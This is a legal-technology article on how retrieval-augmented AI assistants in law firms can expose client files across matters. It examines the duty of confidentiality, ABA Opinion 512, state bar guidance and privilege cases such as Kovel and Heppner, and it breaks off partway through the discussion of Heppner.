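# Client confidentiality and legal privilege when lawyers use retrieval-augmented AI assistants

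## How a retrieval-augmented assistant handles client files, and which rules protect them

A retrieval-augmented assistant is an AI system that searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds, along with the user's question, to a language model, which writes the answer. On its own, the language model has no access to a law firm's files. In a law firm, the collection usually consists of the firm's own briefs, contracts, advice memos and correspondence, some of it decades old.

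Large firms now treat these collections as a commercial asset. Kirkland & Ellis has committed $500 million to building its own AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age* (2026). Clifford Chance and Crowell & Moring have built on OpenAI's GPT models, while Polsinelli bought an enterprise subscription to ChatGPT and the legal assistant CoCounsel. iManage sells document management systems, the central stores where firms keep client files under controlled access. Its assistant used to analyze only the documents a user picked. In January 2026, iManage extended it to the whole platform, so a lawyer can now ask a question without choosing any files, according to General Counsel News' *iManage Enhances Ask iManage With AI-Powered Natural Language Search* (2026).

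Suppose a law firm's assistant indexes every matter the firm has handled. A former supplier is suing one client, Alder, and the firm has written Alder a confidential memo stating the most Alder should pay to settle. Another client, Birch, competes with Alder and has a similar dispute with its own supplier. Birch's lawyer asks the assistant what range such cases settle in. The assistant retrieves the Alder memo because it matches the question more closely than anything else in the firm's files, and bases its answer on that memo. This happens without a security breach or any attempt by Birch's lawyer to find Alder's papers.

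Whether the firm has done something wrong depends on where copies of the memo went and who could read them.

### What happens to a document

*SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems (Bodea, Meisenbacher et al., 2026), divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing often happens months before anyone asks a question.

The software **collects** the firm's documents and converts them to plain text. The Alder memo now exists both in the document management system, where the firm controls who may open it, and in the assistant's storage, where those controls apply only if someone has copied them over. Lawyers also make such copies by hand. Kandace Donovan, who works for the records company LegalRM, describes in the legal technology magazine Peer to Peer (2026) how a lawyer loads a few hundred documents into an AI tool for one review, shares the workspace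 with two colleagues and saves the resulting memo to a personal OneDrive folder. All the copies remain after the matter closes. Donovan knows of a firm that accumulated close to 10,000 unlabeled AI workspaces in a year. Her example is a single unnamed firm, and her company has an interest in the problem, but the risk doesn't depend on the number. An ethical wall, which keeps named lawyers away from a matter, does not apply to files that somebody copies out of the system.

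Next the software **cuts** the text into passages. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for New Jersey's public defenders that split 2,896 briefs, 168 internal documents and 351 public directives into about 140,000 paragraphs. Developers often let neighboring passages overlap slightly to preserve context, so some sentences appear in more than one passage. A passage from the middle of the Alder memo lacks the letterhead and the "privileged and confidential" stamp. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers to label each passage with its headings, timestamps and authorship. A law firm also needs labels for at least the client's name and the people who may read the file.

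An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Many firms rent this model from a provider, so the full text of every file passes through the provider's computers during indexing, including files that no lawyer will ever ask about. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain customer content, for up to 30 days, but it otherwise keeps no lasting copy of what customers send to its embedding service.

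The system **stores** the embeddings in an index. People can't read embeddings, but they are not a form of encryption, and Bodea and colleagues warn that someone who extracts them may be able to reconstruct the sensitive text. The index normally also holds the passages themselves, because the language model needs words to work from, and the review found no paper that proposed a way to protect that stored text. Whoever administers the index can therefore read the Alder memo, and so can anyone who gets access through a badly set permission. If a provider hosts the index, the provider keeps a copy for as long as the firm leaves it there.

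When the lawyer for Birch asks a question, the question is also client information, since it shows that Birch has a dispute and is thinking about settling. The system computes an embedding for the question and retrieves the handful of passages whose embeddings lie closest, sometimes using a slower model to re-rank them. Closeness reflects similarity in meaning, regardless of which client a passage belongs to, so only a separate permission check can keep Alder's paragraph out of the results.

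The system sends the question, the retrieved passages and some standing instructions to the language model. Alder's ceiling and Birch's question are now in the same message, on the computers of whoever runs the model. The model writes an answer, which Birch's lawyer can paste into an email within seconds. If the assistant lists its sources, the lawyer has a chance to notice whose memo it used.

Last, the system **logs** the exchange. Microsoft lets administrators at organizations that use its Copilot assistant search the stored prompts and responses and decide how long to keep them. The log now contains Alder's figure in a conversation about Birch. Deleting the Alder memo from the index would not remove the figure from the log. Bodea and colleagues point out that stored answers can resurface in later queries or reach people who had no right to the original.

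### Three ways to run the system

The steps are much the same everywhere. What differs is whose computers perform them, and on what terms.

With a **consumer chatbot**, a lawyer uploads files to a service on standard public terms. The provider holds the files and the conversation, and the firm may have no record of either. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), the company trains on a consumer's chats only if the user allows it, but it then keeps them for five years. OpenAI also lets consumers choose whether it trains on their data, and by default it does not train on business customers' data. Users may not know whether a chatbot's provider lets staff review conversations, shares information with affiliates, or hands records over in response to legal process (Oklahoma Bar Journal, 2026).

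Using a consumer account isn't always reckless, though. In *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession*, Leben, a law professor and former appellate judge, describes a solo practitioner who pays for a service whose terms rule out training on her inputs and limit retention. She switches off optional data sharing and enters only what the task needs. Leben argues that ethics committees should tell such a lawyer whether those precautions are enough, but rarely do.

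A **provider-hosted enterprise service** runs under a business contract. Microsoft's version builds one index from a customer's text-based files in SharePoint, its document-sharing service. Microsoft stores that index in a container reserved for the customer, does not train its foundation models on the contents, and shows users only material they already have permission to open. That last protection depends on how the customer sets permissions. If the Alder memo sits in a folder that every lawyer at the firm can open, the filter won't block it from the lawyer for Birch. Customers can't turn off the indexing, but they can exclude particular sites.

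Contracts of this kind sometimes include zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that under this arrangement the company does not keep prompts or responses "after a request is processed." Customers need approval for it, and OpenAI still retains images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material. The bigger gap for a law firm is that OpenAI's hosted file storage and vector stores (its name for hosted indexes) are not eligible, and OpenAI keeps their contents until the customer deletes them. A firm could truthfully tell a client that the provider retains no prompts while the provider still holds a searchable copy of the client's file.

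The third option is a **system that the firm runs itself**, with a model on its own servers. No provider receives the files, the questions or the answers. According to Stammbach and colleagues, a legal office might want this because case details it submits to a commercial model may fall outside attorney-client privilege, and an opponent may be able to demand them. They also had doubts about accuracy, and their tool uses a language model only to summarize what the search returns. Many systems that firms describe as their own do not go this far. A firm that writes its own software around another company's hosted model still sends that company passages from its files with every question.

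Running everything in-house does not protect Alder. The leak happens between two lawyers at the same firm, so the memo would still reach Birch's lawyer. Bodea and colleagues found that researchers have concentrated on removing personal details from documents and have focused much less on unauthorized people inside the organization. The consumer chatbot is the worst of the three on most other points, but it is the safest on this one because it can search only the files that somebody uploaded to it.

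### Four protections

The **duty of confidentiality** is a rule of professional conduct. Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt with variations, lets a lawyer reveal information about a client's matter only with the client's informed consent, where the work itself implies permission, or under a listed exception. The duty covers information from any source and, according to the comments in Washington Courts' *Rules of Professional Conduct*, applies where no court is compelling the lawyer to give evidence.

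**Attorney-client privilege** is a rule of evidence that keeps an opponent from obtaining confidential communications between lawyer and client made for the purpose of legal advice. The privilege belongs to the client. Maslon's *Caution* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, warns that putting such communications into a public AI platform might waive (lose) the privilege.

**Work-product protection** covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares because of litigation. An opponent can sometimes obtain factual material by showing a strong need for it, but courts protect a lawyer's opinions and strategy much more strongly.

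**Court orders and client contracts** add further limits. A protective order restricts how the parties to a lawsuit may use confidential material. Leben reports that in March 2026 a federal court in Colorado ordered both sides of an employment case, *Morgan v. V2X*, to stop uploading such material to consumer AI platforms. Corporate clients impose similar limits through written guidelines for their outside lawyers. Donovan gives the example of a bank that requires its work to stay in U.S. data centers and off any tool the firm has not formally approved.

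| Protection | What triggers it | What breaks or ends it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of confidentiality | Any information relating to the representation | Revealing it without authority, or failing to make reasonable efforts to guard it | Professional discipline |
| Attorney-client privilege | A confidential lawyer-client communication for legal advice | Disclosure that destroys its confidentiality | An opponent can demand the communication |
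| Work product | Material prepared because of litigation | Disclosure to an adversary, or in a way that makes an adversary likely to get it | An opponent can demand the material |
| Court orders and client contracts | Material that the order or contract covers | Doing what its text forbids | Court sanctions; a contract claim or a lost client |

The same disclosure can satisfy one rule and break another. Suppose the firm sends the Alder memo to an enterprise provider that has promised not to train on it. Leben reads Rule 1.6 as allowing many such disclosures without specific consent. ABA Formal Opinion 512 requires informed consent for tools whose later answers could reveal what a lawyer typed in, which the provider's promise is meant to prevent. But however good the provider's security is, the upload breaches Alder's guidelines if they require its data to stay in the United States and the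 provider processes it elsewhere. Complying with the ethics rule also doesn't determine how a court will treat privilege, a question on which judges have only begun to rule. In *United States v. Heppner*, a judge refused both privilege and work-product protection to a criminal defendant who had used Anthropic's Claude independently.

The rules also give different results for the answer that Birch's lawyer received. The comments to Rule 1.6, which the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes publishes with that state's version, let lawyers in a firm share client information with each other in the course of the firm's practice unless the client has confined it to particular people. If Alder set no such limit, Birch's lawyer may not have broken any confidentiality rule by reading the passage, but passing Alder's settlement ceiling on to Birch would be a breach. It is less clear whether privilege survives,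 because Alder holds it and never agreed to the disclosure. Work-product protection probably would, since Birch is Alder's competitor and the adversary in the lawsuit is the supplier, who has seen nothing. If Alder's guidelines barred its documents from any AI tool it had not approved, the firm was in breach from the day it indexed the memo, before anyone asked about settlement ranges.

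## The duty of confidentiality when client information goes into software

A firm that indexes the Alder memo copies a client's settlement position onto computers the client may not know about. Whether its lawyers may do that depends first on Model Rule 1.6. Two paragraphs of the rule are relevant to software, and much of the argument about AI is over which one governs an upload.

Paragraph (a) bars lawyers from revealing client information without informed consent, implied authorization or a listed exception. Implied authorization covers a lot of ordinary practice. For example, a lawyer who attaches a client's contract to a court filing doesn't ask permission each time, because filing it is part of the job the client hired her to do.

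Paragraph (c), which the ABA added in 2012, concerns what gets out against the lawyer's wishes. It requires reasonable efforts to prevent accidental or unauthorized disclosure and unauthorized access. If a hacker steals the files of a lawyer who took reasonable care, she has not violated it. Comment 18 lists five factors for judging that care: how sensitive the information is, how likely a disclosure would be without further safeguards, what those safeguards cost, how hard they are to put in place, and how much they would get in the way of representing clients. (Some states number the comments differently. The same text is Comment 17 in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*.)

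The factors conflict for the Alder memo. The memo is highly sensitive, since disclosing one number in it could cost Alder significant money. Without a permission filter, the assistant is likely to disclose the memo's contents to other lawyers in the firm whenever one of them asks a similar question. A filter is probably affordable, because the firm's document system already records who may open each file. But it would also stop lawyers from using other clients' memos, and the firm may have bought the assistant for that purpose.

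According to the Scope section in the American Bar Association's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*, the rules are "rules of reason," and the comments guide lawyers without adding obligations. A client can require special security or give informed consent to less protection. The duty continues after the matter ends, which is awkward for a firm with decades of files, since most of the people and companies in its index may be former clients.

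If handing a file to a provider counts as revealing it, paragraph (a) applies and the lawyer needs consent or implied authorization. If it doesn't, only paragraph (c) applies and reasonable care is enough. The ABA has addressed this question for several technologies since the 1990s, and its answers have not been entirely consistent.

### Email, outsourcing and the cloud

In 1999, the ABA's ethics committee, whose formal opinions interpret the Model Rules, approved lawyers' use of unencrypted email for client messages in Formal Opinion 99-413. The concern was that an online service's staff could open messages on its servers. The committee reasoned that federal law and the providers' own policies limited when staff could do so. Commercial mail carriers also reserve a right to inspect parcels, and a lawyer's use of one is not considered a breach of confidentiality. Leben builds much of his case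 for affordable AI tools on these reasons. For unusually sensitive material, the committee told lawyers to consult the client first.

Nine years later, in Formal Opinion 08-451, the committee was much stricter about outside workers. It allowed firms to send legal and support work to other companies, including companies abroad. But it held that a lawyer's implied authority to share client information inside the firm does not extend to outsiders whom the firm can't effectively supervise. In a typical outsourcing arrangement, the firm needs the client's informed consent before it reveals anything. The committee also recommended written confidentiality agreements and checking whether the outside company works for the client's adversaries.

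Taken literally, that opinion would require consent for many hosted services. The profession took a more permissive approach. In 2012 the ABA revised the comments to Rule 5.3, on supervising nonlawyers, which now give internet storage as an example of an outside service and call for reasonable efforts in using it.

State ethics committees had already been moving in that direction on cloud storage. Arizona's Opinion 09-04, which Shook, Hardy & Bacon quotes, told lawyers who lack the competence to judge computer security to acquire it or consult an expert. New Hampshire's committee adopted what it described as the consensus view, that lawyers may use cloud services if they take reasonable steps to protect sensitive information, and it considered cost and difficulty in deciding what is reasonable. Massachusetts took a similar position in Opinion 12-03 but told lawyers to get express consent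 before putting particularly sensitive material online. In Opinion 820, issued in 2008, New York's state bar considered a case closer to AI, in which an email provider's computers scanned messages to choose advertisements. The committee allowed lawyers to use the service because no person other than the sender and recipient read the messages.

The ABA revisited electronic communication in Formal Opinion 477R in 2017, after years of cyberattacks on law firms. It asked lawyers to identify the threats they face, where client information travels and who stores it, and then to choose protections that suit the material. It did not prescribe particular security measures, and it still considered ordinary unencrypted email acceptable for much routine work. It also said that lawyers may need to discuss the cost with the client when stronger protection is expensive.

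Apart from outsourcing, all of these opinions deal with services that carry or store information. An email service delivers a message to its address, and a storage service returns a file to someone with permission to open it. Neither uses a sentence from one client's file to answer a question about another client. The opinions are therefore a good guide to whether a firm may let a provider hold the Alder memo, but they are much less help when a lawyer working for Birch receives Alder's figure.

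### What Opinion 512 requires

The ABA committee addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued on July 29, 2024. ABA opinions are persuasive and do not bind state bars or courts, but this one has shaped most later discussion.

The lawyer first has to decide whether she will enter any client information into the tool. She doesn't need consent if she only wants ideas for cross-examining an accountant and enters nothing about her case. Removing the client's name does not always avoid the need for consent. Under the comments to Rule 1.6, a lawyer may discuss a hypothetical only if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could identify the client or the situation. If a prompt describes an unnamed manufacturer that has just been sued by its only supplier of an unusual part, anyone in the industry may be able to identify the manufacturer.

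Before entering client information into software, a lawyer must assess who might see it, including the provider's staff, its other customers, and colleagues at the firm. The committee warned that a colleague may get the information without realizing that it came from a client, and so may not protect it. Earlier opinions had hardly addressed this problem.

The next step depends on whether the tool is "self-learning," meaning that it learns from what users enter. The committee worried that such a tool could later reveal one client's information to a lawyer working on a different matter, who might then pass it to another client or file it in court. This can happen even if only one firm uses the tool. A colleague on the wrong side of an ethical wall might see the information, or a colleague might use one client's secret to help another without knowing it was a secret. Because many tools of the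 time were designed in a way that could lead to disclosure, the committee required lawyers to get informed consent before entering client information into them.

To obtain informed consent, the lawyer must give the client her best judgment about why she wants to use the tool, what kinds of information it will receive, how others might use that information against the client, how likely later users are to see it, and how the tool will benefit the representation. The committee said that a general clause in an engagement letter is not enough. A client who signs a clause permitting "the use of artificial intelligence" has learned none of this, and the lawyer may not know it yet either.

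Finally, the lawyer must read and understand any tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who has. Drawing on the older opinions about cloud storage and outsourcing, the committee listed what to look for. The provider should have an enforceable duty to keep information confidential, and should notify the lawyer of a breach or a legal demand for client data. The lawyer should also find out whether the provider keeps the information after the service ends, claims any rights in it, or limits its own liability. An enterprise contract can settle most of these points, while a consumer account usually comes with only standard terms and a few settings.

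### Whether the opinion covers retrieval

A retrieval-augmented assistant under a no-training contract doesn't obviously count as self-learning. The committee loosely defined self-learning tools as ones that learn as they gather more data, and someone could argue that an index that grows with every new file fits this definition. Florida's Ethics Opinion 24-1, from January 2024, more precisely describes a self-learning program as one that adds users' inputs to its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Indexing a memo doesn't change the language model's parameters.

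If consent depends on that definition, a firm may need it for a system that is less likely to leak client information than one that doesn't require it. Suppose one firm uses a model that trains on the Alder memo, while a second firm uses a model that never trains but has the memo in its index. When Birch's lawyer at the first firm asks about settlement ranges, the answer may or may not reflect Alder's figure, since a model that has seen a document once will often fail to reproduce it. The second firm's assistant can find the memo and quote the figure exactly, yet only the first firm needs Alder's consent.

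In the committee's own example, a lawyer receives another client's information, doesn't recognize it, and passes it on. That harm doesn't depend on training either, because retrieval can cause every part of it. The consent requirement could also be read to cover retrieval, since it applies to tools designed so that their output could lead to disclosure. An assistant that searches every matter for every lawyer fits that description reasonably well.

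There is a good argument against requiring client consent before an assistant searches old files. Law firms have let their lawyers search those files for decades without asking each client, and the comments to Rule 1.6 generally let colleagues share what they find. If a lawyer could always find the Alder memo with a keyword search, it is hard to see why a better search engine should require consent. The reply is that a keyword search opens the memo itself, with Alder's name at the top, while an assistant can include the memo's figure in a paragraph about the market, and the lawyer may never learn that it came from a client.

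A more important difference between training and retrieval is that a firm can control retrieval. Training spreads a memo's influence across a model's parameters, and the firm then has no practical way to let Alder's lawyers use that information while hiding it from everyone else. An index stores the passages separately, so the firm can filter them by permission or delete them if Alder objects. Whether a firm-wide assistant is "designed so that" it discloses client information therefore depends largely on how the firm configures it.

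Access controls are also a better protection than consent here. To get valid consent, the firm would have to tell Alder that an AI answer might reveal Alder's settlement ceiling to a competitor's lawyer, and explain how this would help Alder's case. Searching across clients would mostly help the firm and its later clients, so a well-informed company is unlikely to agree. A firm with twenty years of closed matters also could not find many of the people it would have to ask.

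The best reading of Opinion 512 is that a firm needs consent if it leaves client files open to firm-wide retrieval or deliberately reuses identifiable client information across matters. If it enforces matter-level permissions before any passage reaches the model, paragraph (c) and Comment 18 are meant to cover the remaining risk. No ABA opinion has adopted this distinction, so a cautious firm might still ask its current clients for consent. Reusing a contract clause is a much easier case if someone has checked that the clause identifies nobody.

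Permissions inside the firm don't restrict the provider, which may hold its own copy of the index. Protection there depends on contract terms, retention and the older opinions about vendors. Florida's opinion addresses disclosure to the provider but largely leaves out permissions inside the firm. Its committee recommended informed consent before a lawyer discloses confidential information to a third-party AI program, and said consent is unnecessary where no third party receives the information. A Florida firm running a model on its own servers could satisfy that test and still give Alder's figure to Birch.

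### What the states have added

California's ethics committee has since directly addressed leaks between matters. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a version from November 2023. Much of the new material concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction, but it applies well to retrieval. The committee distinguishes between tools that a lawyer prompts in isolation, tools connected to other data, and agents with continuing access to firm systems. Systems with broader access require more care and supervision. Lawyers must limit an agent's access to email, client files and document systems, because a badly configured agent could disclose confidential information, "including across different matters." They must also not let an agent send client information outside the firm without appropriate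 safeguards and human review.

Under the California committee's guidance, a lawyer needs informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that may present "material risks to confidentiality or security." Such risks can come from training, but they can also come from poor security or careless storage. The committee warns lawyers against relying on a vendor's marketing and notes that merely using a product can amount to accepting its terms. This test works better than Opinion 512's for an assistant connected to the whole document store, because a firm can fix the risk or disclose it without having to decide whether indexing counts as learning.

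The 2026 version also drops the earlier instruction, quoted in Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, that a lawyer "must anonymize client information" and avoid entering identifying details. Anonymizing makes some sense for a lawyer typing a question into a public chatbot, but little for a document store, where the facts, dates and amounts that make a memo useful often identify the client. Removing names could even make things worse inside a firm, since a lawyer who saw Alder's name beside the settlement figure would know to stop reading.

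| Guidance | Client consent | Provider's terms | Anonymizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024) | Required before client information goes into a self-learning tool whose output could disclose it | Read them or consult someone who has; check confidentiality, retention, breach notice and liability | No general instruction; no consent needed if nothing about the representation goes in |
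| Florida Opinion 24-1 (2024) | Recommended before a third-party tool receives confidential information; unnecessary if no third party does | Check for an enforceable duty of confidentiality, breach notice, retention and claims to the data | No separate instruction |
| California guidance (2023) | No consent exception in the basic ban on inadequately protected tools | Adequate confidentiality and security protections | Mandatory |
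| California guidance (2026) | Required if the tool may present material risks to confidentiality or security | Look past marketing to terms, policies and vendor documents; consult experts where needed | Instruction dropped |

Other states have mostly favored careful use over prohibition. The Texas ethics committee's Opinion 705 (2025) repeats an earlier warning that lawyers should not needlessly avoid technology that could save clients time and money, but insists that they protect confidentiality. Washington's Advisory Opinion 2025-05 distinguishes consumer tools from those with contractual promises of confidentiality, and cautions lawyers against using a consumer tool if they can't reasonably assure that client information is protected. North Carolina's 2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1 lets lawyers put client information into a third party's program if they are satisfied that the program is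 secure enough, but generally advises them to keep client-specific information out of publicly available tools.

These positions are compatible, but they would not all lead to the same advice about the same product. Leben's solo practitioner, for example, has a paid consumer account with short retention and no training on her inputs. Under Opinion 512 she may not need consent, because of the no-training term. Florida's recommendation to get consent still applies, because a third party receives the information. In California she has to decide whether the remaining risk is material, and in Washington whether standard terms count as reasonable assurance. A lawyer in a large firm with a negotiated contract would find all four questions easier.

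The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) argues that AI creates no new ethical duties and only puts existing ones in a new setting. Its guidance applies to solo practitioners, small firms and large firms, while acknowledging that their resources and risks differ. Leben and the lawyers who read the rules more strictly disagree mainly about whether a smaller budget can justify a weaker safeguard.

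Bar associations kept working on AI through the second half of 2026. In August the New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026) addressed lawyers' use of AI to record, transcribe and summarize conversations with people who are not their clients. One of that association's committees wants a national AI framework written into the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. On October 31 the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 96-page document with separate guidelines on data governance, conflicts of interest, vendors and agents.

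On December 3, Robert (2026) reported in the ABA Journal article *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that a Florida Bar committee would vote the following week on an advisory opinion about AI agents, with a final vote likely in the spring. The draft gives the example of an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar. The agent might read her email, record and transcribe her meetings, contact the people attending and draft agendas, and each task carries its own risks. The draft recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. Such an agent collects client information without anyone deciding to upload it, so the lawyer may never reach the point at which Opinion 512 expects her to stop and ask for consent.

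### Reasonable care or an enterprise contract

Leben thinks the profession has made the duty of confidentiality stricter than it is. He says the AI debate has neglected implied authorization. If a provider's access to client information is narrow, limited by law or contract, and incidental to the service, he argues, the lawyer either has not "revealed" anything or has made a disclosure the client impliedly authorized. Either way, she can use the tool without asking the client each time. He argues that Opinion 512 fits this reading because its consent requirement depends on the tool's design and does not cover AI as a category.

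He then turns to Comment 18, which lists as a factor the likelihood of disclosure without an additional safeguard. Leben reads this as a question about marginal risk. Replacing a tool that trains on client information with a paid subscription that doesn't train on it removes a large risk. Moving from that subscription to a negotiated enterprise contract may remove a small one, at a price many solo lawyers can't pay. Comment 18 also lists cost as a factor, but Opinion 512 includes the other factors and not cost in its own account of what lawyers must weigh. Leben says that if lawyers had to adopt every better product once it went on sale, the minimum standard would rise whenever a vendor released a more expensive tier. He accepts, however, that some material, such as sealed records whose release would cause grave harm, may call for enterprise protection or no AI at all.

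Others read the rules more strictly. Keith Fisher's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, a Business Law Today article quoted by Leben, treats Opinion 512 as recommending informed consent before lawyers use any client confidences in generative AI tools. Jeanne Huey, writing for the ABA's litigation section, says lawyers should get consent even for a firm's "closed system." Florida's Opinion 24-1 permits AI only where a lawyer can "reasonably guarantee" that she will meet her ethical obligations, which is a stricter standard than making an effort to meet them.

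Leben's reading fits the text of the rule better. Rule 1.6(a) lists implied authorization alongside consent, and requiring consent every time would make implied authorization redundant. The Scope section's phrase "rules of reason" also supports him. But he doesn't discuss Opinion 08-451, which denied that implied authorization reaches outside companies in a typical outsourcing arrangement. The 2012 comments weaken that opinion without overruling it, so a strict disciplinary committee could still cite it against a solo lawyer who relied on Leben's argument. Leben concedes that no formal opinion has yet explicitly stated his conclusion or applied the cost factor to the choice between consumer and enterprise AI.

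Leben's argument is also mainly about providers. The closed-system reading goes too far if it means that every internal tool requires consent, but Huey's concern is real, because a system that no outsider can reach can still pass information between clients. Leben's examples hardly raise this issue, since a solo practitioner usually knows what is in her own files. He describes a personal-injury lawyer who opens a separate workspace to summarize medical records, uploads only the records she needs, has the system replace names with pseudonyms in the summaries, and deletes the workspace afterwards. He offers this as a way to reduce the risk from the provider. It also keeps one client's records out of answers to questions about other clients, which a firm-wide index does only if somebody has set up the permissions.

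Leben's marginal-risk test is harder for the large firm to pass. Suppose the firm already has an enterprise contract that bars training on its data and keeps retention short, and its assistant searches every matter for every lawyer. Tightening the contract further would reduce a risk that is already low. Copying the existing file permissions into the index would reduce a much larger one, probably at modest cost. The Wisconsin Lawyer's *Closed Source, Open Liability* (2026) similarly advises firms to examine their data organization and internal safeguards as well as their vendor contracts. Under Comment 18, a firm that did not copy the permissions would struggle to show that its efforts were reasonable, however much it had paid for the contract.

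## Attorney-client privilege and disclosure to an AI provider

A firm can satisfy Rule 1.6 and still lose an argument about privilege. Bar committees ask whether a lawyer took reasonable care of a client's information, while a judge decides whether a particular communication is privileged and whether the client has since waived that privilege, usually because an opponent wants to read it. If the supplier suing Alder learned that Alder's lawyers had put the settlement memo into an assistant run by another company, it could argue that the memo was no longer confidential and demand a copy.

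### What the privilege covers and how a client loses it

Under the usual federal test, a communication is privileged if it is between a client and a lawyer, the client intends to keep it confidential and does so, and its purpose is to get or give legal advice. The Alder memo easily meets this test, but the facts behind it aren't privileged. If the supplier asks when Alder stopped paying, Alder has to answer, even if it told its lawyer the date in confidence. Whoever claims the privilege has to prove it, and judges read it narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of court. They still recognize it because clients who fear exposure tell their lawyers less and then get worse advice.

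A client who voluntarily shares a privileged communication with an outsider generally waives the privilege. If Alder's chief executive forwards the memo to a friend at another company, the supplier can probably get it. But Roth and Wexler (2026) explain in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that the law requires reasonable steps, not perfect secrecy. A client who confides in an impostor keeps the privilege if she reasonably believed he was a lawyer. Roth and Wexler also point out that only the client can waive the privilege. In *Carmody v. Board of Trustees of the University of Illinois* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a lawyer's accidental email had not waived the client's privilege.

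People often confuse losing a privilege with never having had one. Roth and Wexler imagine a client who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank, then writes the same thing in his diary. The diary entry doesn't waive the privilege for what he told the lawyer, so the police can't question the lawyer about it. But the entry itself was never privileged, and the police can use it if they find it. Both issues arise with AI assistants. A client who asks a chatbot for legal advice has to show that the exchange is privileged. When a law firm loads the Alder memo into an assistant, the memo is already privileged, and the firm has to worry about waiver.

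### Accountants, interpreters and other helpers

*United States v. Kovel* (1961), from the federal appeals court in New York, is the leading case on when a lawyer's use of help from nonlawyers breaks confidentiality. Louis Kovel, an accountant at a tax law firm, refused to tell a grand jury what a client had said to him. Judge Henry Friendly compared him to an interpreter. An interpreter's presence doesn't end the privilege when a client speaks only a foreign language, and complicated accounts can be a foreign language to a lawyer. Friendly's test was whether the helper was "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the client's consultation with the lawyer. There was no privilege if the client wanted the accountant's own advice.

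In *United States v. Adlman* (1995), the same court rejected a privilege claim under *Kovel* because almost nothing written at the time supported it. A company's vice president for taxes, who was also a lawyer, had asked the company's regular accounting firm to analyze a planned restructuring. The company later said that the accountants had been helping him give legal advice, but they had no separate engagement for the job, so it looked like part of their ordinary work.

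Communications with a third party aren't privileged just because they help the lawyer. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), a lawyer talked to an investment banker to understand a deal, and the court found no privilege even though the conversations had significantly helped the lawyer. The federal appeals court in Boston held in *Cavallaro v. United States* (2002) that the third party's help must be nearly indispensable or serve some specialized purpose, and that convenience isn't enough. By contrast, an unpublished 2020 decision, *Sampedro v. Silver Point Capital*, upheld privilege for communications that included a consulting firm because the firm was essential in interpreting large quantities of data.

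*Sampedro* is the closest of these cases to a retrieval-augmented assistant. If Alder's lawyer uses one to find the dozen relevant emails among half a million, the assistant does much the same work as the consulting firm. If she uses it to polish the wording of a letter, it looks more like a convenience. But *Kovel* matters only if the assistant, or the company behind it, counts as a helper rather than a tool like a word processor, to which no one applies the test.

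### What the judge decided in *Heppner*

In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal trial court in Manhattan became the first American court to rule on whether privilege covers a client's conversations with a chatbot. The client had acted alone in using the chatbot.

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a corporate executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was a target, Heppner used the publicly available version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write reports on his possible defenses. His lawyers hadn't suggested it. When the FBI arrested him that November, agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed privilege, arguing that Heppner had given Claude information he got from them, had written the reports in order to talk to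 them, and had later shared the contents with them. The government agreed not to read the documents until the judge ruled.

Rakoff ruled from the bench on February 10, 2026, and explained his reasons in writing a week later. He found that the documents failed at least two of the three elements, and perhaps all three.

He held that privilege requires a lawyer and a client, and that the claim failed on this ground alone because Claude is not an attorney. Some commentators had compared a chatbot to an online word processor, but he replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either.

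On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025. According to the opinion, Anthropic told users in the policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators. It could also disclose personal data in connection with litigation, even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. He didn't discuss which settings Heppner had chosen, although Anthropic's consumer terms later that year let users choose whether it trained on their chats.

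Rakoff called the purpose element a closer call, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But since Heppner acted on his own, the judge asked only whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving it. Heppner later sent the documents to his lawyers, but a document that isn't privileged when it is created does not become privileged because a lawyer receives it.

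Two other passages matter more to law firms. In a footnote, Rakoff wrote that even if the information Heppner got from his lawyers was privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by typing it into Claude, because Anthropic was a third party like any other. Rakoff also wrote, citing *Adlman* and *Kovel*, that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent.

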